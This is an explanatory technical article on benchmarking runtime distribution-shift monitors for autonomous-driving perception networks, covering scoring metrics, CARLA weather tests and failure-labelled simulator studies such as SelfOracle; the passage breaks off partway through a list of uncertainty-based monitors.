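# How runtime shift monitors for driving perception are benchmarked

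## What a shift monitor is and how a benchmark scores it

A runtime shift monitor runs beside a vehicle's perception network, the neural network that turns camera images into a description of the road, and scores how unlike the training data the current frame is. When the score passes a set limit, the monitor raises a warning, and the vehicle can then brake, return control to a driver or switch to a simpler controller. Engineers add one because neural networks tend to work less well on images unlike their training data, often without any sign of this in their output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it returned a digit with 91% confidence.

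Ordinary runtime checks compare a measured state with a rule, but Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that nothing on board a vehicle can confirm whether an object the network reported is really there. A monitor therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. A benchmark measures how reliably the monitor gives higher scores to shifted frames than to normal ones, using frames that researchers have sorted beforehand, which is narrower than measuring safety.

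### From a frame to a decision

A camera frame reaches the network as a grid of numbers. The network passes them through a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input, so a network with $L$ layers computes $f^L(\dots f^2(f^1(x)))$ for a frame $x$. Each layer consists of neurons, which in the simplest design compute a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a fixed function to the result. This function is very often the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a frame are its activations. Early layers hold the raw detail of the image and later layers hold more of its interpretation, according to a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*.

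The network's output depends on the task. A classifier gives the whole image one label, an object detector draws labelled boxes around cars and pedestrians, and a semantic segmentation network gives every pixel a label such as road, sky or vehicle.

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, sort monitors by whether they read the input, the internal layers or the output of this chain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple input monitor for cameras on landing aircraft. It measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image, and flags the image if any of the four lies outside the usual range in the training set. An output monitor may simply use one minus the classifier's top confidence. Most monitors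 in driving benchmarks reduce what they read to a single novelty score per frame, then compare that score with a threshold to accept or flag the frame.

An early example of the internal kind comes from Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. After training, they ran the training images through the network again. For each image the network classified correctly, they recorded which neurons in a layer near the output were on (above zero) and which were off, as a string of ones and zeros. The monitor stores a separate collection of these strings for each class. During driving, the network assigns a class to each new image, and the monitor raises a warning if the image's string is not in that class's collection. In their example, the network classifies a scooter as a car, but the scooter's string matches none of those recorded for cars in training.

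Exact matching would raise far too many alarms, so Cheng and colleagues allowed a tolerance in Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. If the monitor has stored 001, a tolerance of one also accepts 101, 011 and 000. In a benchmark, the distance to the nearest stored string is the novelty score and the tolerance is the threshold. The researchers chose the tolerance using labelled validation images, increasing it step by step until images with unfamiliar patterns were also likely to be misclassified.

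On-off patterns discard how strongly each neuron activates. Some other monitors keep the lowest and highest value each neuron reached in training. Others use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of activations lies from the training average, accounting for neurons that rise and fall together. It can therefore detect a combination of activations that never occurred in training, even when each activation is normal on its own.

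### Two kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in how scenes look while the kinds of object in them stay the same. The distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A camera that starts to blur or fog thicker than the designers anticipated also produces covariate shift.

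Semantic shift is the appearance of objects or scene content absent from the training classes. Ferreira and colleagues discuss a dog that crosses the road in front of a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset with no class for dogs. They call this "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for known objects in unfamiliar forms, such as an overturned truck or pedestrians in winter coats when the training images came from summer. Dario and colleagues put new classes and odd versions of old ones under one heading. The overturned truck is a borderline case on any definition, and some changes mix both kinds of shift. For example, a car built for American roads and exported to Britain meets different weather, vehicles and road layouts.

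The distinction affects how to interpret a score. A pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian, and the network may well detect her, but it has no correct label for the dog.

### The steps that protocols share

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, set out a test procedure for driving monitors, which they called supervisors. The experiments on shift monitors mostly follow the same order of work, even where the details differ:

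1. Choose the perception network to monitor and freeze it. Monitors that read its layers are only comparable if they all read the same network.
2. Fit the monitor on training frames, for instance by storing activation patterns or learning the usual range of each neuron.
3. Assemble the test frames. In-distribution (ID) frames are those that the benchmark treats as drawn from the training conditions; out-of-distribution (OOD) frames are those that it treats as shifted and that the monitor should flag.
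4. Compute a novelty score for every test frame.
5. Set a threshold, if the chosen metric needs one.
6. Report the metric.

In one case, Henriksson and colleagues used 7,629 simulator images of sunny motorway driving as training data and held back 788 more as ID test frames. The OOD frames were either 787 images of foggy driving or 488 images from a town. The town images are a less clean test of covariate shift than the fog images because the scene content changes too. The researchers also prepared a version with real footage from DR(eye)VE, a set of 74 five-minute driving videos with notes on light and weather. Daylight footage without rain supplied the ID frames, and night and rain footage supplied the OOD frames.

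In step 3, a random split can put one video frame in the training set and a nearly identical neighbouring frame in the test set, which makes the ID frames look more familiar than frames from a new drive would. Dario and colleagues avoided this in their landing data by keeping all images of a runway on the same side of the split between training and validation. For road data, the natural unit would be the drive or the route. Near-copies also mean that a test set contains less independent data than its frame count suggests. For the same reason, *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot arm, recommends resampling whole episodes rather than single steps when computing confidence intervals.

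### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

The most common metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD frames flagged against the share of ID frames flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area has a simpler reading, which Hendrycks and Gimpel give: it is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the positive class outscores a randomly chosen member of the other. For a shift monitor,

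$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{OOD}} > s_{\text{ID}}),$$

where $s$ is the novelty score and a tied pair counts as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ordering is 1.

Suppose a test set has three ID frames that score 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD frames that score 3, 5 and 6. Pairing each ID frame with each OOD frame gives nine pairs, and a pair is in the right order if the OOD frame scores higher. The OOD frame at 3 scores higher than the ID frames at 1 and 2 but lower than the one at 4, which gives two correct pairs. The OOD frames at 5 and 6 score higher than all three ID frames, which gives six more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

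AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten does not change it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents, states that AUROC also does not depend on how common each class is, so copying each ID frame a hundred times does not change it either.

The AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the share of OOD frames in the test set. Precision is the share of flagged frames that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD frames that the monitor flags. In the six-frame example, lowering the threshold first catches the OOD frames scored 6 and 5 with no false alarms, so precision stays at 1. To catch the last OOD frame, scored 3, the monitor must also flag the ID frame scored 4, and precision drops to 3/4. The average precision over the three catches, a usual estimate of the area, is 0.92. A monitor that scored frames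 at random would get an AUPR of about the share of OOD frames (0.5 here), which is close to zero when shifts are rare. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without the class proportions.

FPR95 evaluates a monitor at one threshold instead of averaging over all of them. The threshold is set so that the monitor accepts 95% of ID frames. FPR95 is the share of OOD frames that it then wrongly accepts, so lower is better. With only three ID frames, accepting at least 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold sits just above 4. The monitor then also accepts the OOD frame that scores 3, and FPR95 is 1/3. A monitor that accepts 95% of ID frames still raises many false alarms, one every two seconds on average with a camera that delivers ten frames a second.

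Papers differ in which class they call "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID images as positive, so its "FPR at 95% TPR" is the FPR95 just defined. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats OOD samples as positive, and under the same name it reports the share of normal samples wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the shifted ones. *Structural Attention-Based Recurrent Variational Autoencoder for Highway Vehicle Anomaly Detection* (2023), which works with vehicle trajectories, does the same. The two quantities can differ a lot. If the OOD frame at 3 had scored 1.5, FPR95 would still be 1/3, but catching every OOD frame would mean flagging two of the three ID frames, so the other version would be 2/3.

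Other metric names are also confusing. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) lists a metric called FNR@95TNR. When the unsafe samples are the OOD frames, this metric equals FPR95, and the TPR@95TNR of Ferreira and colleagues equals one minus it. Henriksson and colleagues use "FNR95" for a different quantity, the share of outliers the monitor still accepts when it is so strict that it rejects 95% of the normal frames.

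None of this affects the AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pair in the same order. It does change the AUPR, which some papers report twice, once with each class as the positive class. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) reports "AUPR In" and "AUPR Out" next to the AUROC and the false positive rate. From here on, a higher score means a more novel frame, OOD is the positive class for AUROC and AUPR, and FPR95 is the share of OOD frames accepted when 95% of ID frames are accepted.

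### Where protocols part ways

Two benchmarks can follow all six steps and report the same metric, yet measure different things. The most visible choice is the source of the OOD frames. Researchers can change the weather in a simulator, add artificial noise or fog to recorded images, take frames from another dataset, or record real rain and darkness.

The rule that makes a frame count as OOD is less visible. It may be based on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a traffic-sign detector developed for Europe. The rule may instead be based on the training data, in which case a rare European sign with only a handful of training images may also count as OOD. Or it may depend only on whether the network makes a mistake. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution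 Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for this last rule, reasoning that a monitor exists to discard wrong predictions and that novelty is a poor proxy for error.

Benchmarks can label frames by weather or by whether the network made an error, and this choice can change how the same monitor scores on the same frames are judged. If the detector finds every car in a foggy frame, a monitor that flags the frame is right under weather labels but wrong under error labels. Error labels also require ground truth and a definition of failure. Failure is easy to define for a classifier but harder to define for a network that outputs a steering angle, which is always off by some amount. A risk-coverage curve, which plots the error among accepted predictions against the share of predictions accepted, similarly includes the network's own errors in the evaluation.

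Evaluations also differ in how they set the alarm threshold. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists, but Dang and colleagues stress that it does not identify one. A common method is to set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores on normal data. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* uses the 95th percentile on a clean run, and notes that an alarm rate computed on that same run is only a check of the calibration. Other methods add shifted data. Dang and colleagues compare tuning sets made of ID samples alone, ID samples with examples of the shift under test, ID samples with other shifts, and all of these together. Tuning on the shift under test is suspect because developers who already had such examples would normally have trained on them.

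Monitors also differ in which network layer they read and what task that network performs. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) separates normal from adverse driving images using the sixth block of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that was never adapted to driving. Cheng and colleagues instead read a layer close to the output of the classifier they wanted to protect. Among the monitors that Schotschneider and colleagues tabulate, one reads the fully connected layers of a camera-based object detector, and another reads early, middle and final layers of a detector that works on laser scans. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidance on which layer to monitor, and report that the better choice varies by dataset.

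## Weather changes in the CARLA simulator

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that renders towns, traffic and weather, and returns the images that a camera on a simulated car would record. Researchers can set cloudiness, rainfall, puddles, fog density and wind, mostly on a scale from 0 to 100, and the height of the sun in degrees. To build a benchmark, they can choose a range of these values as the training conditions and label every frame outside that range as out-of-distribution (OOD).

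*SHIFT* (Sun et al., 2022), a large driving dataset rendered in CARLA, defines "small rain" by four settings: 70% cloudiness, 20% precipitation, 60% puddles and 3% fog density. It also contains drives in which the light or weather changes gradually, so that researchers can measure how perception degrades as the shift grows.

### Three novelty scores beside a depth network

Many monitors tested on simulated driving use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and then rebuilds the image from them. *Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving* (Hell et al., 2021) compared two VAE scores and one other score on driving camera data.

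Their baseline was reconstruction error, the difference between a frame and the VAE's rebuilt copy. The premise is that a VAE rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The second score, likelihood regret, starts from $\mathcal{L}(x; q)$, the VAE's estimate of how probable a frame $x$ is when $q$ describes its latent variables. The trained encoder supplies one description, $q_{\text{enc}}$. The monitor then searches for the description that suits this single frame best, and the score is the improvement:

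$$\text{LR}(x) = \max_{q}\, \mathcal{L}(x; q) - \mathcal{L}(x; q_{\text{enc}}).$$

For a familiar frame, the encoder's first output is close to the best one, so the regret is small. The search has to run again for every frame, which is a lot of computation for a vehicle's onboard computer. The third score, SSD, uses no reconstruction. A network first learns image features without human labels, for example by matching two altered copies of the same picture. The score is the distance between a new frame's features and those of the training frames.

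Hell and colleagues ran reconstruction error, likelihood regret and SSD alongside a network that estimates each pixel's distance from the camera, and compared the scores with that network's error. Reconstruction error failed to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution frames in some scenarios. Likelihood regret and SSD separated them fairly well, and both correlated strongly with the depth error.

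The baseline may be weak because fog and darkness remove detail, and a picture with little detail is easy for a VAE to rebuild even if it wasn't trained on similar pictures. Raw VAE likelihoods have a related fault. In *Robust Outlier Detection by De Biasing VAE Likelihoods* (Chauhan et al., 2022), a VAE trained on small greyscale pictures of clothing assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. Among the clothing pictures, it assigned the highest likelihoods to those with many black pixels. The ranking of methods also fits a newer comparison on driving data, *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), in which distance-based monitors were the most consistent across three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks, while reconstruction-based ones fluctuated.

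Checking a monitor's score against depth error is closer to what a vehicle needs than checking it against a weather label, but the correlation depends on the mix of frames. Suppose a test set has 100 clear frames with low scores and low errors, and 100 heavily shifted frames with high scores and high errors. The correlation over all 200 is strong even if the score doesn't show which frames within each group have larger errors. A car driving in steady rain needs that information because its frames are all shifted.

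Plotting the network's error and the novelty measure over a single drive makes the link between them easier to inspect. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) did this in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* for a simulated car whose network estimates the distance to the car ahead. On a shifted drive, the error grew to almost 11 metres and the novelty measure also rose. For comparison, the distance network in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021), a CARLA braking test with 15,920 training images, had an average error of 0.06 metres on its test images. In the 2020 study, the novelty measure also rose briefly on a normal drive because the variational autoencoder could not reconstruct a speed-limit sign properly, then fell once the car had passed the sign.

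### A limit on the rain scale

*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) sets the boundary between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data at a point on CARLA's own scales. The simulated car used DAVE-II, an NVIDIA network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. The training set had eight scenes of 750 images each, with precipitation and brightness between 0% and 50%.

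Each test scene lasted 20 seconds, or 260 frames. One stayed within the training ranges throughout. In the others something changed after two seconds:

| Test scene | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | precipitation 40% | precipitation 60% |
| High brightness | brightness 25% | brightness 60% |
| Both | precipitation 50%, brightness 40% | precipitation 75%, brightness 60% |
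| New road | familiar road | road absent from training, weather within range |

In a preliminary example, changing the rain setting to 60% caused the steering network to make errors, and the car hit a side wall. The benchmark labels frames by the rain setting, regardless of whether the car crashes.

The monitor was a β-VAE, a VAE with an extra weight, β, that can push individual latent variables to follow individual features of the scene. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose the 5 latent variables out of 30 that responded most when rain or brightness varied. The novelty score of a frame measures how far those five lie from a standard bell curve. The monitor compares this score with the scores of 2,000 calibration frames from the training conditions, and the share of calibration frames that score at least as high is the frame's p-value, $p_i$. One low p-value proves little, so the monitor combines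 the last 20:

$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=t-19}^{t} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\,\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7, so only a run of low p-values makes $M_t$ large. At every frame, the monitor adds $\log M_t$ to a running total, subtracts 14, and sets the total to zero if it is negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes 100.

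This waiting delays the alarm, which came an average of 12.6 frames after the change, or about one second at the simulator's 13 frames per second. The car was moving at 0.5 metres per second, so it travelled about half a metre in that time. At 50 km/h, with the same frame rate and settings, it would have travelled about 13 metres.

Ramakrishna and colleagues report an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 96.98% over the normal scene, the scene with both changes and the new road. In a shifted scene, 234 of the 260 frames come after the change, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would get an F1 of about 95% on that scene. If the frames of all three scenes were pooled, its score would drop to 75%, because every alarm in the normal scene would be false. The paper also swaps the formulas for precision and recall. This doesn't affect F1, which treats the two alike,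 but the "minimum sensitivity" of 96%, which the paper bases on recall, may really be a precision.

A range also describes the steering network's training data only loosely. The training scenes contained precipitation at only 0%, 5%, 40% and 50%, so a frame at 20% would count as in-distribution although the network was never trained on that setting. The scene with both changes starts at 50% rain and 40% brightness. Each value is within range, but no training scene combined heavy rain with high brightness, so the supposedly normal opening of that scene was a new combination.

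The monitor raised an alarm at once on the new road, although rain and brightness were within range. This alarm is correct if the researchers list the road as a condition, but would count as false if they listed only weather. Ramakrishna and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding two smaller monitors, one for rain and one for brightness, each tracking the latent variable most sensitive to its feature. Both stayed below their thresholds on the new road, suggesting that something else had caused the alarm.

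Exact labels helped to build the monitor as well as to test it. To choose the five latent variables, the researchers needed scenes that differed mainly in rain or mainly in brightness. Without that selection, they had to use every latent variable, which gave a best F1 of 89.73% and raised processing time from 74 milliseconds to about 400. A new frame arrived every 77 milliseconds.

nuImages, by contrast, is a set of real street photographs. Its labels were coarse, and sequences that differed in only one feature were hard to find. The resulting test had 30 normal images and 70 shifted ones, in which the shift was an absence of traffic or pedestrians, not a change in weather. The monitor flagged 65 of the 70 shifted images.

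### Weather painted onto clear drives

In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) instead treated clear daytime driving in CARLA as normal and all bad weather as OOD. They used 33 clear drives for training and calibration and kept another 27 for testing. The OOD drives were the same 27 with rain, fog, snow or darkness added. The streets and traffic are therefore identical in the normal and OOD test drives, so a monitor cannot score well by recognising a new place.

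Kaur and colleagues added the weather effects with Automold, a program that edits finished road images, rather than with CARLA itself, and made the effects gradually stronger along each drive. This method is close to artificial image corruption, even though the underlying images come from a simulator. Because the weather sets in gradually, someone has to decide at which window a drive becomes OOD, and the reported detection delays depend on that decision.

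CODiT works on windows of 16 frames. During training, the researchers play clear-weather windows at double speed, shuffle them, reverse them, partly reverse them or leave them alone, and a network learns to identify which change they made. At test time, the monitor makes such changes and uses the network's error in identifying them as the novelty score. It repeats this 20 times, turns each error into a p-value and combines the p-values. The researchers expect a network trained on clear drives to do worse at this task when fog or snow covers the scene.

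The researchers compared CODiT with three earlier monitors: the reconstruction method of Cai and Koutsoukos, the β-VAE, and a monitor from Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, which reads optical flow, the apparent motion of pixels between frames. These are the AUROCs that Kaur and colleagues obtained:

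| Added condition | VAE reconstruction | β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.997 |
| Snow | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Night | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction method is close to chance in every row. The β-VAE does very well on snow and night but falls below chance on fog, where it tended to score foggy windows as more normal than clear ones. In the earlier study, it reached an F1 of nearly 97% on changes in rain, brightness and road, and Ramakrishna and colleagues had picked its latent variables for their response to rain and brightness. Kaur and colleagues trained their version on different drives, so the two results are not a controlled comparison. Still, they give little reason to expect that a monitor proven on one kind of bad weather will work on another.

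The optical-flow monitor's result at night shows that a monitor can have an AUROC that looks moderately useful and still perform poorly at a usable threshold. Its AUROC was 0.75, but at a threshold that accepted at least 90% of normal windows, it flagged only 0.4% of the night windows and took about 85 windows on average to raise its first correct alarm. Feng and colleagues had included darkness in their own tests, simulating it by lowering the brightness of normal images.

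Kaur and colleagues built a second test, the replay set, by picking a random frame in each clear drive and repeating it until the end, as if the camera had frozen. Every frame is an ordinary picture of a clear day, and only the sequence is abnormal. The reconstruction method and the β-VAE both did poorly, as expected of monitors that score frames one at a time. CODiT did better than the optical-flow monitor. A frozen camera is a real hazard, but a much simpler check might catch it, because sensor noise makes successive images from a working camera differ slightly even when the car is still.

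*Detecting What Matters* (2025) does not treat weather as OOD. Its normal data covers several CARLA towns and weather conditions, and its OOD cases are 11 added objects, such as a hay bale, a mailbox and a shopping bag. Flagging a frame because of rain would be an error here, although it would be correct in Kaur's benchmark.

### Other towns, noise and unrelated photographs

Chen and Wang (2025) used the widest spread of OOD images in *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology supervised at Volvo Cars. They trained YOLOv5s, a small and fast object detector, on 32,608 CARLA images. Their monitor takes features from the detector's hidden layers and measures the straight-line distance from a new image's features to the centre of the training features. The detector already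 computes these features, so the monitor adds little computation.

Chen and Wang compared four groups of images. Frames from Town10, a city-centre map, mostly had distances of 180 to 200. Adding Gaussian noise (random grain) or mosaic noise (coarse blocks) raised the distances somewhat. Images from other CARLA towns fell between about 220 and 260, and unrelated photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday pictures, fell between 260 and 280. Chen and Wang used a histogram of these distances to set a threshold of 240.

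The photographs, which include many animals, are the easiest part of the test. In the thesis their distances do not overlap with those of Town10 at all, and a much cruder monitor might separate a kitchen or a giraffe from a rendered street. When a benchmark pools easy and hard cases, the easy ones raise the overall score in proportion to their number. If a share $w$ of the OOD frames is easy and the rest is hard, then

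$$\text{AUROC} = w \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{easy}} + (1-w) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{hard}}.$$

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.6 on heavier rain and 1.0 on animal pictures would have an overall AUROC of 0.8 if the test set contained equal numbers of each. With nine animal pictures for every rainy frame, the overall AUROC would rise to 0.96, even though the monitor is no better at detecting rain. Vehicles encounter rain far more often than animal pictures, so benchmarks should report the AUROC for rain separately.

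The middle groups are less clear than they appear in the histogram. Distances for the other towns fall on both sides of the threshold of 240, so the monitor accepts some of their frames as normal. Chen and Wang also describe training the detector on seven CARLA maps, while the OOD test treats only Town10 as familiar. If the other towns were among those seven, the test required the monitor to flag places the detector had been trained on. The normal group came from the training set, so its distances are probably smaller than those of new Town10 frames would be. COCO's 80 categories include cars and buses, which the detector had been trained to find, so not every photograph is "unrelated".

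Chen and Wang checked whether distance tracks the detector's performance. They measured performance with intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the detected and true object regions divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. As they increased either kind of noise, distance rose and IoU fell. Gaussian noise generally reduced performance more. This is better evidence for the monitor than the separation of animals from streets.

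Chen and Wang's final experiment is weaker. For noisy images with distances between 235 and 245, removing the ones the monitor flagged raised the mean IoU from 0.0284 to 0.0354. The thesis presents this as a 24.6% improvement, but an IoU of 0.035 means the detector finds almost nothing, so the images the monitor accepted were still useless for driving. They did no tests with a real camera.

### Simulator settings as a definition of OOD

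In a simulator, researchers can send the same car down the same street twice and change only the rain, which no one can do outdoors. The labels are also exact and quick to produce. Chen and Wang's software labelled 2,300 images in two minutes because CARLA already records which object every pixel belongs to. CARLA can also supply the true distance of every pixel, the ground truth needed to score a depth network.

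*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a confidence model for a simulated car. The model takes the weather, road type and speed as direct inputs, and a script changes CARLA's weather during the drive. A real vehicle would have to estimate the weather from its sensors, and errors in that estimate would affect the confidence value.

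CARLA's weather settings are exact, but different settings can produce nearly identical images. Halin and Piérard (2024) show two such images, one with a cloudless sky and 50% fog density and the other with full cloud cover and 12.5% fog density. A benchmark with a limit of 25% fog would label the first OOD and the second ID, and no image-based monitor could be expected to tell them apart. Any limit also separates frames with nearly identical settings. If the limit is 50% precipitation, for example, a frame at 51% counts as shifted and one at 49% as normal, though the perception network may handle both equally well. Guérin and colleagues' objection that novelty is a poor proxy for error applies especially to such frames. A depth network and an object detector may also fail under different conditions, so a sensible limit for one could be wrong for the other.

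The other gap is between the rendered image and one from a real camera. In real rain, drops on the lens or windscreen distort the view, dirt blocks part of it, and headlights scatter on wet glass. The camera also lengthens its exposure in poor light, suppresses noise, sharpens edges and compresses the image, so bad weather changes the processing as well as the scene. CARLA's camera can imitate some optical effects, such as lens flare, but its weather settings control the air, sky and road and don't add water or dirt to the lens. Chen and Wang used Gaussian and mosaic noise as substitutes for dust and stains, but both cover the whole frame evenly, whereas a real smear may cover only one corner.

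These omissions could distort a monitor's result in either direction. Rendered rain may be easier to detect than real rain because its texture is regular, or real rain may be easier because drops on the lens alter the image more than falling rain does. A monitor fitted to rendered frames might also flag every real frame, including clear ones, because the rendered frames lack the ordinary grain of a camera sensor. Ramakrishna and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues, and Chen and Wang did not repeat their weather or noise shifts with a camera in real bad weather, so we cannot tell from their scores which of these possibilities holds. Distinguishing them would require a benchmark that compares synthetic and real rain.

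## Simulated drives labelled by failure

One protocol labels a frame positive if the vehicle crashes or leaves the road soon afterwards, whatever the weather, so the monitor has to predict failures. The CARLA weather tests instead label frames by the simulator's settings.

This protocol suits networks that output a steering angle, because researchers can record whether the car stayed on the road without deciding how large an error in the angle counts as a mistake.

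### SelfOracle and the Udacity simulator

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Stocco, Calzana and colleagues tested a monitor called SelfOracle on simulated drives. They needed drives that ended in failure, but the public recordings from Udacity, an online education company, contain no crashes and no cars leaving the road. They also wanted to control when unfamiliar conditions appeared, so they used Udacity's driving simulator, in which a neural network steers a car around a track. This is a closed-loop test for the steering network, because each error changes the car's position and therefore the next camera frame. The researchers ran the monitor outside this loop, on the recorded frames afterwards, so its alarms never slowed the car.

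The researchers added a day-night cycle, rain, snow and fog to the simulator. Rain ranged from 100 to 10,000 particles a second, and each effect grew and faded over 60 seconds, so the car drove the same stretch of track in many conditions. They also wrote a detector that logged every collision and departure from the road and then returned the car to the track.

Three steering networks each drove three tracks in eight conditions, which gave 72 simulations of two laps each at up to 30 mph. One network used the DAVE-II design, which Ramakrishna and colleagues later used in CARLA. The conditions were the sunny weather of the training drives, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each of the last three. All three networks could drive several sunny laps without failing, so the changed conditions probably caused most of the failures.

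The researchers then cut the drives into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds, and labelled them by working backwards from each failure:

- The 50 frames just before the failure get no label. They represent the time a safety system would need to react.
- The 30 frames before those form the positive window, in which the monitor should raise an alarm.
- The 60 frames after the failure get no label either, because the car is still recovering.
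- The remaining windows without a failure are negative, including those in heavy rain.

At ten frames per second, a positive window runs from about eight to five seconds before the failure, so an alarm two seconds before the crash gets no credit.

SelfOracle's score is the error with which an autoencoder rebuilds the camera frame, averaged over the last few frames. To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on sunny training frames. If $F(x)$ is the share of the fitted curve below $x$, the threshold for an accepted false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$ is

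$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon).$$

In the example, the curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 0.065 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. This method needs no examples of failure or bad weather, so it avoids tuning the monitor on the same shift used to test it.

The researchers tried five kinds of reconstruction network. They also rebuilt an earlier method, DeepRoad, which measures how far a frame's features lie from those of the training images. These are some of the results at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, pooled over the three steering networks:

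| Monitor | AUROC | Failures predicted | False alarms in changed conditions | False alarms in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | 0.92 | 77% | 12% | 4.6% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.91 | 72% | 11% | 5.2% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.92 | 10% | 0.7% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 0.80 | 33% | 10% | 5.4% |

Both autoencoders had false-alarm rates in sunshine close to the intended 5%, which supports the Gamma method of setting thresholds. The same method set the threshold far too high for the LSTM, which predicts each frame from the ones before it. As a result, the LSTM predicted only one failure in ten, although it ranked windows almost as well as the VAE.

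In the paper's results table, the VAE predicted 77% of failures at a setting where its false-alarm rate in sunshine was 4.6%. At the stricter setting of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.2%, but the VAE predicted only 56% of failures. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's introduction, which pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving.

The 12% figure for changed conditions depends on a counting rule. After one false alarm, the researchers left out any that directly followed it, reasoning that the safety system would already be running. They counted 16,242 negative windows for a monitor that never raised an alarm, but only 8,649 for the VAE. The missing 7,593 windows appear to be repeated false alarms. If so, the VAE was in alarm during about 53% of the negative windows. The rule is reasonable if the first alarm hands control to a driver for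 the rest of the trip, but much less so if the car slows down until the alarm clears, because it would then be slow for about half the drive.

Even with this rule, only 28% of the VAE's counted alarms came before a failure. That is still much better than guessing, since only about 3% of windows were positive.

One result suggests that SelfOracle may be detecting weather more than danger. Stocco and colleagues found that its performance fell only slightly when they moved the positive window back to six seconds before the failure, although failures should be harder to predict further in advance. They warn that this may be because some degree of unusual weather was nearly always present on their tracks. A monitor that only measured rain would also have raised alarms long before a crash in the rain.

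### Failures in sunshine

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) includes failures that happen in good weather. It uses three sets of drives in the Udacity simulator, with 265 failures in total. The extreme-weather set had 21 one-lap drives in the same conditions as the SelfOracle study. The moderate set had 30 drives in milder rain, fog or snow, without the extreme set's strong changes in light. The third set had sunny weather but faulty steering networks, which were created by mutation testing, in which researchers deliberately introduce defects such as inadequate training.

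The study compared SelfOracle with three monitors:

- A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the steering network, trained from different random starting points. The score is how much their steering angles disagree.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random neurons switched off, and again measures the disagreement.
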